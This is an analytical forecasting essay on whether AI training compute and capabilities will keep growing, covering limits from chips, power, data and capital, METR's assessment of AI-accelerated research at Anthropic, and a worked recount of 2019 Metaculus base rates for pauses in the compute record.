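Events since then have given this argument mixed support. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is triple that of 2025, so its spending has not slowed. Data centre construction fits the argument better. The record for the largest single data centre grew 3.3× a year from August 2024, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would clearly exceed xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, now a common unit of computing power). Epoch AI then foresees a return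 to trend, with Meta's Hyperion site reaching 3.7 million by January 2028, but this would be only a partial return because the fitted trend line gives a little over 5 million for that date.

By a rough calculation, Colossus 2 could keep training on trend through such a pause until about July 2027, if its owner used it for nothing else. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 implies a run of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in that month. At 40 percent utilisation, the site would need about 11 months for that run at 16-bit precision, which is over the ideal length, but less than six at 8-bit precision. Developers can also link several sites, although Epoch AI regards that as uncommon so far. Edelman and Ho applied their argument to a company's total compute, and thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year until 2026 or 2027 if companies gave them a larger share of it.

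### A rising share of the world's chips

A company can increase its compute faster than the chip industry grows only by taking chips that others would have used. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI) used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million then in operation.

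Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long frontier labs might keep growing their compute faster than the world total. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, and theirs grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry. For the whole industry to grow 4× a year, its capital spending would have to more than double every year.

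The same reasoning applies to the largest training run. If runs stop getting longer, growth in their compute falls from 5× to 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.57× a year. If world capacity grows 2.6× a year, the share of it that the largest run uses while under way grows 3.57 ÷ 2.6 = 1.37× a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

At the end of 2025, the largest data centre had the computing power of 470,000 H100s, about 3 percent of the world's operating total. The share used by a training run that filled the largest data centre would grow to about 6 percent in early 2028 and 12 percent in the spring of 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, assumes that one run could use about 26 percent, so on these numbers the share would not limit growth this decade. It would if developers kept increasing training compute 5× a year and used more chips to make up for the growth that longer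 runs no longer provided. The share would then nearly double each year and pass 26 percent in early 2029.

These results are fragile. Epoch AI earlier estimated that world capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, and at that rate the share would take almost nine years to double instead of two. Quarterly additions may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the slowdown statistically insignificant, and it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The example also ignores changes in precision and utilisation, assumes that run length stops growing on a single day, and treats the world's chips as one pool, although a developer can train only on the chips it controls.

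It also leaves out competition from users. Running finished models, known as inference, uses many of the same chips as training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, and most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, finds that demand for inference is growing much faster than supply, and chip rental prices had risen by around 30 percent that year. A company might therefore earn more by serving customers than by training a larger model. Better efficiency offsets some of this pressure. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6×.

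### Power, data and capital

The power needs of leading systems double every year. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) in 2026, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion. Four more doublings would bring a single site to nearly 18 GW in 2030. The largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, can supply 6.8 GW, and the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia together had connections for 5 GW in 2024. One site can't plausibly stay on this trend, so developers would have to spread training runs across several sites. Expanding the grid is also slow. New transmission lines take about ten years, and the wait to connect a power plant recently averaged five years, although companies can build gas and solar plants in under two.

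The supply of training data limits how much compute a run can usefully use, and this limit grows with the square of the data. A common rule for making the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For D tokens, the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens then gives 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that size in autumn 2028. Images and video might triple the supply of data. Developers can also have models generate training text, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this would double the compute needed. The range of estimates for the data limit is by far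 the widest of any constraint, so it only weakly supports any particular date.

Capital is probably the strongest part of the case. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that absolute limits were still far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. In 2026 capital spending on AI alone is approaching that rate, which is almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026 this spending was on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which further growth would depend on savings, borrowing or new shareholders. Their spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year. If the full $1 trillion grew at that rate, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or 6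 to 7 percent of world output.

Revenue could justify some of that spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors who believed AI could do a large part of their work might rationally spend trillions. So a forecaster who expects the capital limit to hold is also predicting that AI will not become that useful in time.

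### What a slowdown would do to the time horizon

If compute slows, ability might slow with it. Whitfill and colleagues model the link for METR's time horizon. They let the horizon Y depend on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E, and may get harder to find as A rises:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

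Here λ measures the returns to experimental compute, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into growing λ/β times as fast. The growth rate of the horizon is then:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. Given the steady growth of both horizon and compute up to 2025, ε must be constant in this model. If training and experimental compute slow together, the horizon slows in proportion, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

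The researchers tested whether ε is constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The relation flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

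Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the paper estimates that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Smaller slowdowns have modest effects. If growth in all research compute fell from 5× to 3.6× a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to almost nine months. If only growth in compute for final training runs slowed, and compute for experiments kept growing fivefold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to just under eight months, using the paper's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β.

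The model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers could matter much more, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes that scarce compute would prevent such a loop. The model is also hard to square with recent data. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled more than twice as fast as the calculation assumes, without a matching rise in compute growth. Something other than compute has evidently been driving the horizon, so a compute slowdown may not slow it when the model predicts.

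### The case that growth can last until 2030

The most detailed reply to the pessimists is a 2024 feasibility study in which Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Epoch assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a developer could secure only part of the total supply.

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
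|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between and within chips | Current hardware designs | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chip supply. That size matches 4× yearly growth from the largest runs of 2024. An on-trend run would need only about 6 GW, because chips would become more efficient and the work would be spread over more months. Linking distant sites looked workable, since even on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, a 300-day run could synchronise about 240 million times, enough for some 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

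Two years later, supply is mostly ahead of the study's projections. The study projected that the best-supplied US developer would have about 8 GW for a single training run in 2030. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. Those totals include inference, so they overstate what one run could use. For chips, the study estimated that a training run that kept to the trend would need a world supply of about 100 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.6× a year, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

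The estimate for delays has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips starts to limit training runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the size the feasibility study allowed, unless developers can process much more data in parallel at each step. Lohn and Musser had already called data movement between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027.

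The study also covered only what was possible, not whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that growth in compute, investment, data and energy would likely continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Epoch AI also published Edelman and Ho's opposite forecast that month.

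The two forecasts are closer than they sound, because reaching the 2030 target doesn't require fivefold annual growth. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest run grows 5× a year, it will reach that level in spring 2029. At 3.6× a year, the rate if runs stop getting longer, it will get there in spring 2030, and at 2.6×, in autumn 2031. A forecaster could accept the feasibility study in full and still expect the growth rate to fall by a quarter or more before the decade ends.

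## The view that AI progress will outrun its past trend

AI could improve faster than before even if growth in physical compute slows. Better algorithms raise effective compute without more chips, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces them. Forecasters who expect an acceleration think the past rate underestimates future progress, because it comes mostly from years when people did nearly all of that research.

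### How the feedback would work

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour. The extra labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. The extra effort produces still more capable models.

Whitfill and colleagues left AI labour out of their main model, but it is easy to add. Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute adds θ percent to research labour, and 1 percent more labour adds φ percent to research effort. If physical compute stays constant:

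growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφθ − β)

A and β mean the same as in their model, while λ now measures the returns to research effort as a whole. Progress accelerates by itself if φ × θ × (λ/β) is greater than 1. If λ/β is 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated for compute rather than labour, and φ is 0.5, then θ must exceed 2.1. A tenfold rise in effective compute would then have to multiply research labour about 127-fold. Davidson now thinks that capability raises research labour much more than it had seemed to, but has only slightly revised the estimate of how much labour raises total effort.

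A weaker feedback loop would still make a forecast based on the old trend too low. If algorithms improve 3× a year and physical compute grows 5×, effective compute grows 15× a year. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and physical compute growth stays the same, algorithms improve 9× a year and effective compute grows 45×. This doubling therefore raises the growth of effective compute by only about 40 percent, from 1.18 to 1.65 orders of magnitude a year.

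### The 2025 pilot forecast

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on how likely a much larger acceleration was. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The survey defined growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a team would have to increase compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt.

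The experts' median forecast was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR says even the current pace may require unsustainable investment. Recent growth rates support these doubts about compute. Frontier training compute grew about 4.2× a year after 2018, so tripling that rate, measured in orders of magnitude, would mean growth of 74× a year. If compute per dollar improved 1.35× a year, spending would have to rise 55-fold annually.

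If algorithms improved 3× a year from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew about four-million-fold over those six years. Matching that growth in two years would require effective compute to grow 2,000× a year. If physical compute grew 5× a year, algorithms would have to improve 400× a year, more than five times their old pace measured in orders of magnitude. A forecaster can give this a 20 percent chance and still give a much higher probability to the trend steepening by less.

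The organisers also asked what participants would forecast if AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians were 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. This condition nearly closed the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

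Eighteen people are too few for precise medians, and on several questions they disagreed by orders of magnitude. The question would also be hard to settle because it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models perform equally well.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3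 times.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on it since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier published estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

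Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

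A rough calculation suggests caution about the 1.9 figure. If index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and physical compute keeps growing 5× a year, algorithms must now be improving about 34× a year instead of 3×. That is possible, but the result could also mean that benchmark scores have begun to overstate general progress. METR notes that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

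Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

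Anthropic's wording shows how much can depend on a threshold. Its public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

### Testing for a change of slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of ability by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on models released in the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Curves that bend to follow noise score worse on this test because they predict later models badly.

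Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fit these best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth upward curves fit nearly as well, so the test can't show whether the rate changed once or is still rising. The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had just a year of data from before reasoning models.

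The date of the change is uncertain too. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and that the time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

These tests use very few models. Epoch AI lists six record scores by non-reasoning models between May 2024 and early February 2025. The confidence interval for one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, runs from 124 to 137, a range equal to nearly a year of progress at the current rate. For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of a fitted slope is s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)², where s is the typical scatter around the line, t is each release date and t̄ is the average release date. The table assumes that s is 1.5 points.

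| Models | Period covered | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 1.8 points a year |
| 6 | 6 months | 3.6 points a year |
| 3 | 3 months | 8.5 points a year |

METR's new trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. The difference would be obvious with six models over a year, but within two standard errors with three models over three months.

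The choice of curve is a bigger problem than scatter. dprkay replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That slope would add about 24 points over the next year, compared with 29 on METR's line and 15 if the slope had not changed after the jump. METR argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

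More data may not soon settle whether AI progress will outrun its past trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### From finished tasks to faster research

Another approach is to measure how well AI agents do research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models.

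These results put the 50 percent time horizon on OpenAI's everyday research at roughly two to four hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's test suite becomes unreliable. Using OpenAI's data, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real-world horizons at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, success rates will understate the progress.

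Forecasters still have to convert finished tasks into research speed. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that it was producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and can partly replace the researcher's other work, and vice versa, a standard economic formula gives a gain in research speed of 8^0.5, or 2.8×. Kwa concluded that every model considered implied a gain of more than 2×, although others at METR disagreed.

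The result assumes that a line of code is still as useful as it used to be. One objection is that code that is easy to produce lets people test more ideas without finding good ones more often. The assumption matters even more now, because Anthropic's October securities filing reported daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, for which the same formula gives 6.7×.

Surveys don't give a firm figure either. In a May 2026 survey by METR, respondents reported a median gain of 1.4× to 2× in the value of their work, but 3× in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on Anthropic's higher figure of 4×, if that figure means that AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything.

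### Turning the evidence into dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses estimates of this kind to predict when AI will automate coding. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose over its human software engineers if it could use only one or the other for coding. The group's model estimates how much effective compute such an AI requires, then simulates how quickly compute, human researchers and AI labour will produce that amount.

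The original version set the requirement using METR's time horizon. The forecasters came to see this as a serious weakness because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. Their mid-2026 update also sets the requirement using company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They give uplift the most weight.

The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what Anthropic's employee surveys imply, it would take 15 months. With a five-month doubling time but a current uplift of only 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as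 roughly a lower bound, it would take 44 months.

The update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. It also lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after full automation, because it accounts for the time developers need to train new models before they benefit from new algorithms. The published dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without being slowed by government action or anything else, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be.

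Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates, but the methods aren't fully independent, since the same person chose the inputs for each. Another forecaster started with the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and lowered it to 60 percent to allow for problems the model might omit.

### Limits on experiments, and one-off gains

Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, so extra labour may soon run short of experiments. Economists often describe such a limit with this formula:

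research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and E is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The more negative ρ is, the worse labour substitutes for compute. The table holds compute constant.

| ρ | Effort with 4× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 1.8× | 3.3× | 4× |
| −0.25 | 1.9× | 5.3× | 16× |
| Close to 0 | 2.0× | 10× | None |

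Davidson argues that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strictest of these limits but not one that takes effect later. This is because the cases in the table are almost indistinguishable with four times the labour, although their ceilings are far apart. METR found no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment. AI could also get more out of experimental compute by choosing better experiments. In preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments on tasks with checkable answers.

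The speed-up may also have a cause that won't repeat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved along a roughly straight line. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI's models had made about a year earlier. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, similarly predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

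A self-sustaining feedback loop should make the slope keep rising, whereas a one-off gain should leave it steady or let it fall back. One year of data is hardly enough to tell them apart. But even a temporary speed-up would leave the index higher than the old trend would have. From October 2026, Anthropic's index would gain 45 points in three years at the old rate and 87 at the new one. If the new rate lasted one more year and then returned to the old one, the gain would be 59.

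## Which base rate applies: a worked example from 2019

To get a base rate for a pause in compute growth, a forecaster has to decide which past cases to count and how to count them. Three Metaculus questions from 2019 show how much the base rate depends on those choices. Each asked whether, by 2024, the compute record would have gone two years without growing by a given factor, which was 2×, 8× or 32× depending on the question.

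A Yes meant that growth had fallen short of the question's threshold. The thresholds of 2×, 8× and 32× over two years correspond to yearly growth of 1.4×, 2.8× and 5.7×, while OpenAI's published trend implied about 130× in two years. Growth below 2× is also below 8× and 32×, so a consistent forecaster's probability of Yes had to rise with the threshold.

### The workshop

According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the questions ran on a separate Metaculus site, where the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Around April 2019, a group of forecasters spent an hour on the three questions in an online workshop, and their shared notes survive.

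Some of the question's detailed rules survive only in those notes. A training run counted from the date it was first announced publicly. Its compute was the number of operations used to train one system, excluding any search over designs or settings, and an operation counted the same at any numerical precision. If a developer gave few details, an order-of-magnitude estimate might be enough to resolve the question. If it wasn't, the question might have to wait or resolve as ambiguous.

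For a base rate, the participants looked at five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The record at least doubled in four of them, rose at least tenfold in three (the closest threshold to 8× that they counted), and rose at least 32-fold in one or two (the exact count was hard to read off OpenAI's chart). The table compares the share of periods that fell short with the participants' probabilities. The medians cover the five or six people who gave single numbers at the start, and the last two columns show the two complete sets of final estimates.

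| Growth in two years | Periods that fell short | Median initial estimate | Final estimate A | Final estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2× | 20% | 20% | 25% | 14% |
| Less than 8× | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Less than 32× | 60–80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Some participants used methods other than the count. One assumed that compute per dollar and spending would each double every year. Compute would then grow 4× a year, or 16× in two years, which is above the 8× threshold but below the 32× one. Another pointed out that to avoid any 32× shortfall, the record would have to grow 32-fold about two and a half times over, or roughly 5,800-fold in total. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, Carey's figure, and prices stayed constant, the last run would cost $58 billion. A third expected a slowdown unless extra compute began to earn much more money or hardware started to improve faster.

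### One period or any period

A participant then asked whether the group was counting the right thing. The questions were about whether any two-year period within about five years would fall short, so the relevant base rate is the share of five-year spans that contain at least one such period, not the share of two-year periods that fall short.

Five years contain two separate two-year periods. If the two are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of a doubling, the chance that at least one lacks a doubling is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. For a tenfold rise, which has a 60 percent chance in each period, the corresponding figure is 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent. For a 32-fold rise, which has a 20 to 40 percent chance in each period, it is between 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent and 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent.

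Final estimate A is fairly close to these figures. One of the initial forecasts (20, 40 and 60 percent) matches the uncorrected rates exactly, which may be a coincidence.

The correction still doesn't go far enough, because a two-year interval can start on any day. Suppose that new records arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that each at least doubles the old one. If a given two-year period has a 20 percent chance of no record, they arrive about once every 15 months, and the chance of a pause somewhere in five years depends on which intervals count:

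| Intervals that count | Chance that at least one has no doubling |
|---|---|
| One two-year period | 20% |
| Two periods, end to end | 36% |
| Four overlapping periods, one starting each January | 51% |
| Any two-year interval within the five years | 64% |

Overlapping periods share years, so they aren't independent. Four independent periods would give 59 percent, not 51. But allowing every start date still raises the probability a lot, and the wording of the questions suggests that every start date counted. On this model, a forecaster who accepted the workshop's 20 percent should have given the doubling question a probability of nearly two in three.

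### Recounting the periods

The 20 percent is itself doubtful. OpenAI published worked calculations for about a dozen of the systems in its series, and its chart put AlphaGo Zero at around 1,800 petaflop/s-days, as reported in iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. Taking the largest of these runs at the end of each year gives the following growth over two years:

| Period, from year-end to year-end | Record at start, petaflop/s-days | Record at end | Growth |
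|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | 0.0054 | 0.098 | 18× |
| 2013 to 2015 | 0.0062 | 0.30 | 48× |
| 2014 to 2016 | 0.098 | 79 | 810× |
| 2015 to 2017 | 0.30 | 1,800 | 6,000× |
| 2016 to 2018 | 79 | 1,800 | 23× |

All five periods have a tenfold rise and three have a 32-fold rise, a much better record than the workshop found. The workshop's tally fits the same data exactly if each year's largest run is compared with the next year's. That gives growth of 1.1×, 16×, 3×, 260× and 23×, which makes four doublings, three tenfold rises, one clear 32-fold rise and one near miss. So whoever did the counting probably measured one-year growth and labelled it two-year growth.

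The recount also depends on a guess. The figure of 79 for Google's 2016 translation system includes a factor of about 32, which OpenAI added to allow for an unknown amount of training data. Without that factor, the largest ordinary training run of 2016 would be an image-recognition network at 5 petaflop/s-days, and growth from 2016 to 2018 would be 360× instead of 23×.

Year-end snapshots also hide that the trend, known for tenfold growth a year, began with almost two years of little growth, at least in OpenAI's worked examples. AlexNet appeared in September 2012, and until September 2014 the largest run among those examples was only about 7 percent bigger. The larger dataset of 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) has two more records in that gap.

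### Why a record pauses

A record changes only when someone announces a bigger run, so it rises in steps even if budgets and hardware improve smoothly. The workshop participants estimated that the compute record was broken about once a year. Suppose new records arrive at random, once a year on average, and each is ten times the last. The underlying growth rate is then a constant tenfold a year. Even so, 14 percent of two-year periods would contain no record, and 41 percent would contain at most one, leaving growth over the two years below 32×.

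Unusually large runs lengthen the pauses. If a run is k times above the trend and the trend grows by a factor g each year, the trend needs this long to reach double the record:

years until the next doubling = log(2k) ÷ log(g)

If a training run uses ten times as much compute as the trend predicts, the trend takes 1.9 years to reach twice that run's compute at 5× growth per year, or 2.1 years at the post-2018 rate of 4.2×. One unusually large project can therefore produce a two-year interval in which the record for training compute doesn't double, even while everyone else's training runs keep growing at the usual pace.

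AlphaGo Zero was such a project. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs because a few expensive outliers dominate such trends. They separated the very largest systems from the rest and found that the compute used to train the rest had doubled every 4.5 months between AlexNet and the end of 2017, and every 4.2 months from then until early 2022. Compute for ordinary notable models kept growing in those years even though the record stalled.

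### What happened to the record

The table combines OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero with Epoch AI's figures for GPT-3 and the 2023 models. The two middle values come from a later Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. It resolved at 13,500 petaflop/s-days for one date, and that figure probably refers to Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia. For later dates, it resolved at 31,700 and then 321,000.

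| Announced | System | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.9× |
| October 2021 | Probably Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4× |
| Before March 2023 | Largest run according to Metaculus | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.3× |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 7× |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5× |

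On these figures a two-year interval without a doubling did occur, starting in October 2017, so all three questions should have resolved Yes.

Afterwards, record training compute grew at close to the usual rate, by 4.3× a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Measured from AlphaGo Zero instead, growth was only 2.6× a year, entirely because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier.

The compute figures for AlphaGo Zero (2017) and GPT-3 (2020) are so close that it isn't clear whether the record doubled between them. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three. If AlphaGo Zero used a third of the published figure, GPT-3 used six times as much compute, but if AlphaGo Zero used three times the published figure, GPT-3 used less. Lyzhov (2021), whom Sevilla and colleagues cite, put the ratio at 1.5×. In Sevilla and colleagues' own dataset, AlphaGo Zero ranks above GPT-3, and one reader noted that the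 record stood until August 2021.

### The AlphaStar estimates

A bigger dispute concerned AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind announced it in January 2019 and said each agent had trained on 16 of Google's AI chips in a league that ran for 14 days. An early estimate assumed the league grew to 600 agents, with an average of about 300 training at once, and came to 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The workshop notes give 10,000 to 25,000 petaflop/s-days and infer that tenfold yearly growth was continuing.

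DeepMind's paper that October described a newer version, with 12 agents that each trained on 32 chips for 44 days. Someone used those details to calculate a total of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader replied that this calculation counted each chip as a board of four, and put the total at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40.

| AlphaStar's compute, FLOP | Compared with AlphaGo Zero | Longest interval without a doubling |
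|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^24 | 15× | January 2019 to March 2023 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 1.3× | October 2017 to May 2020 or later |
| 6 × 10^22 | 0.4× | October 2017 to May 2020 or later |

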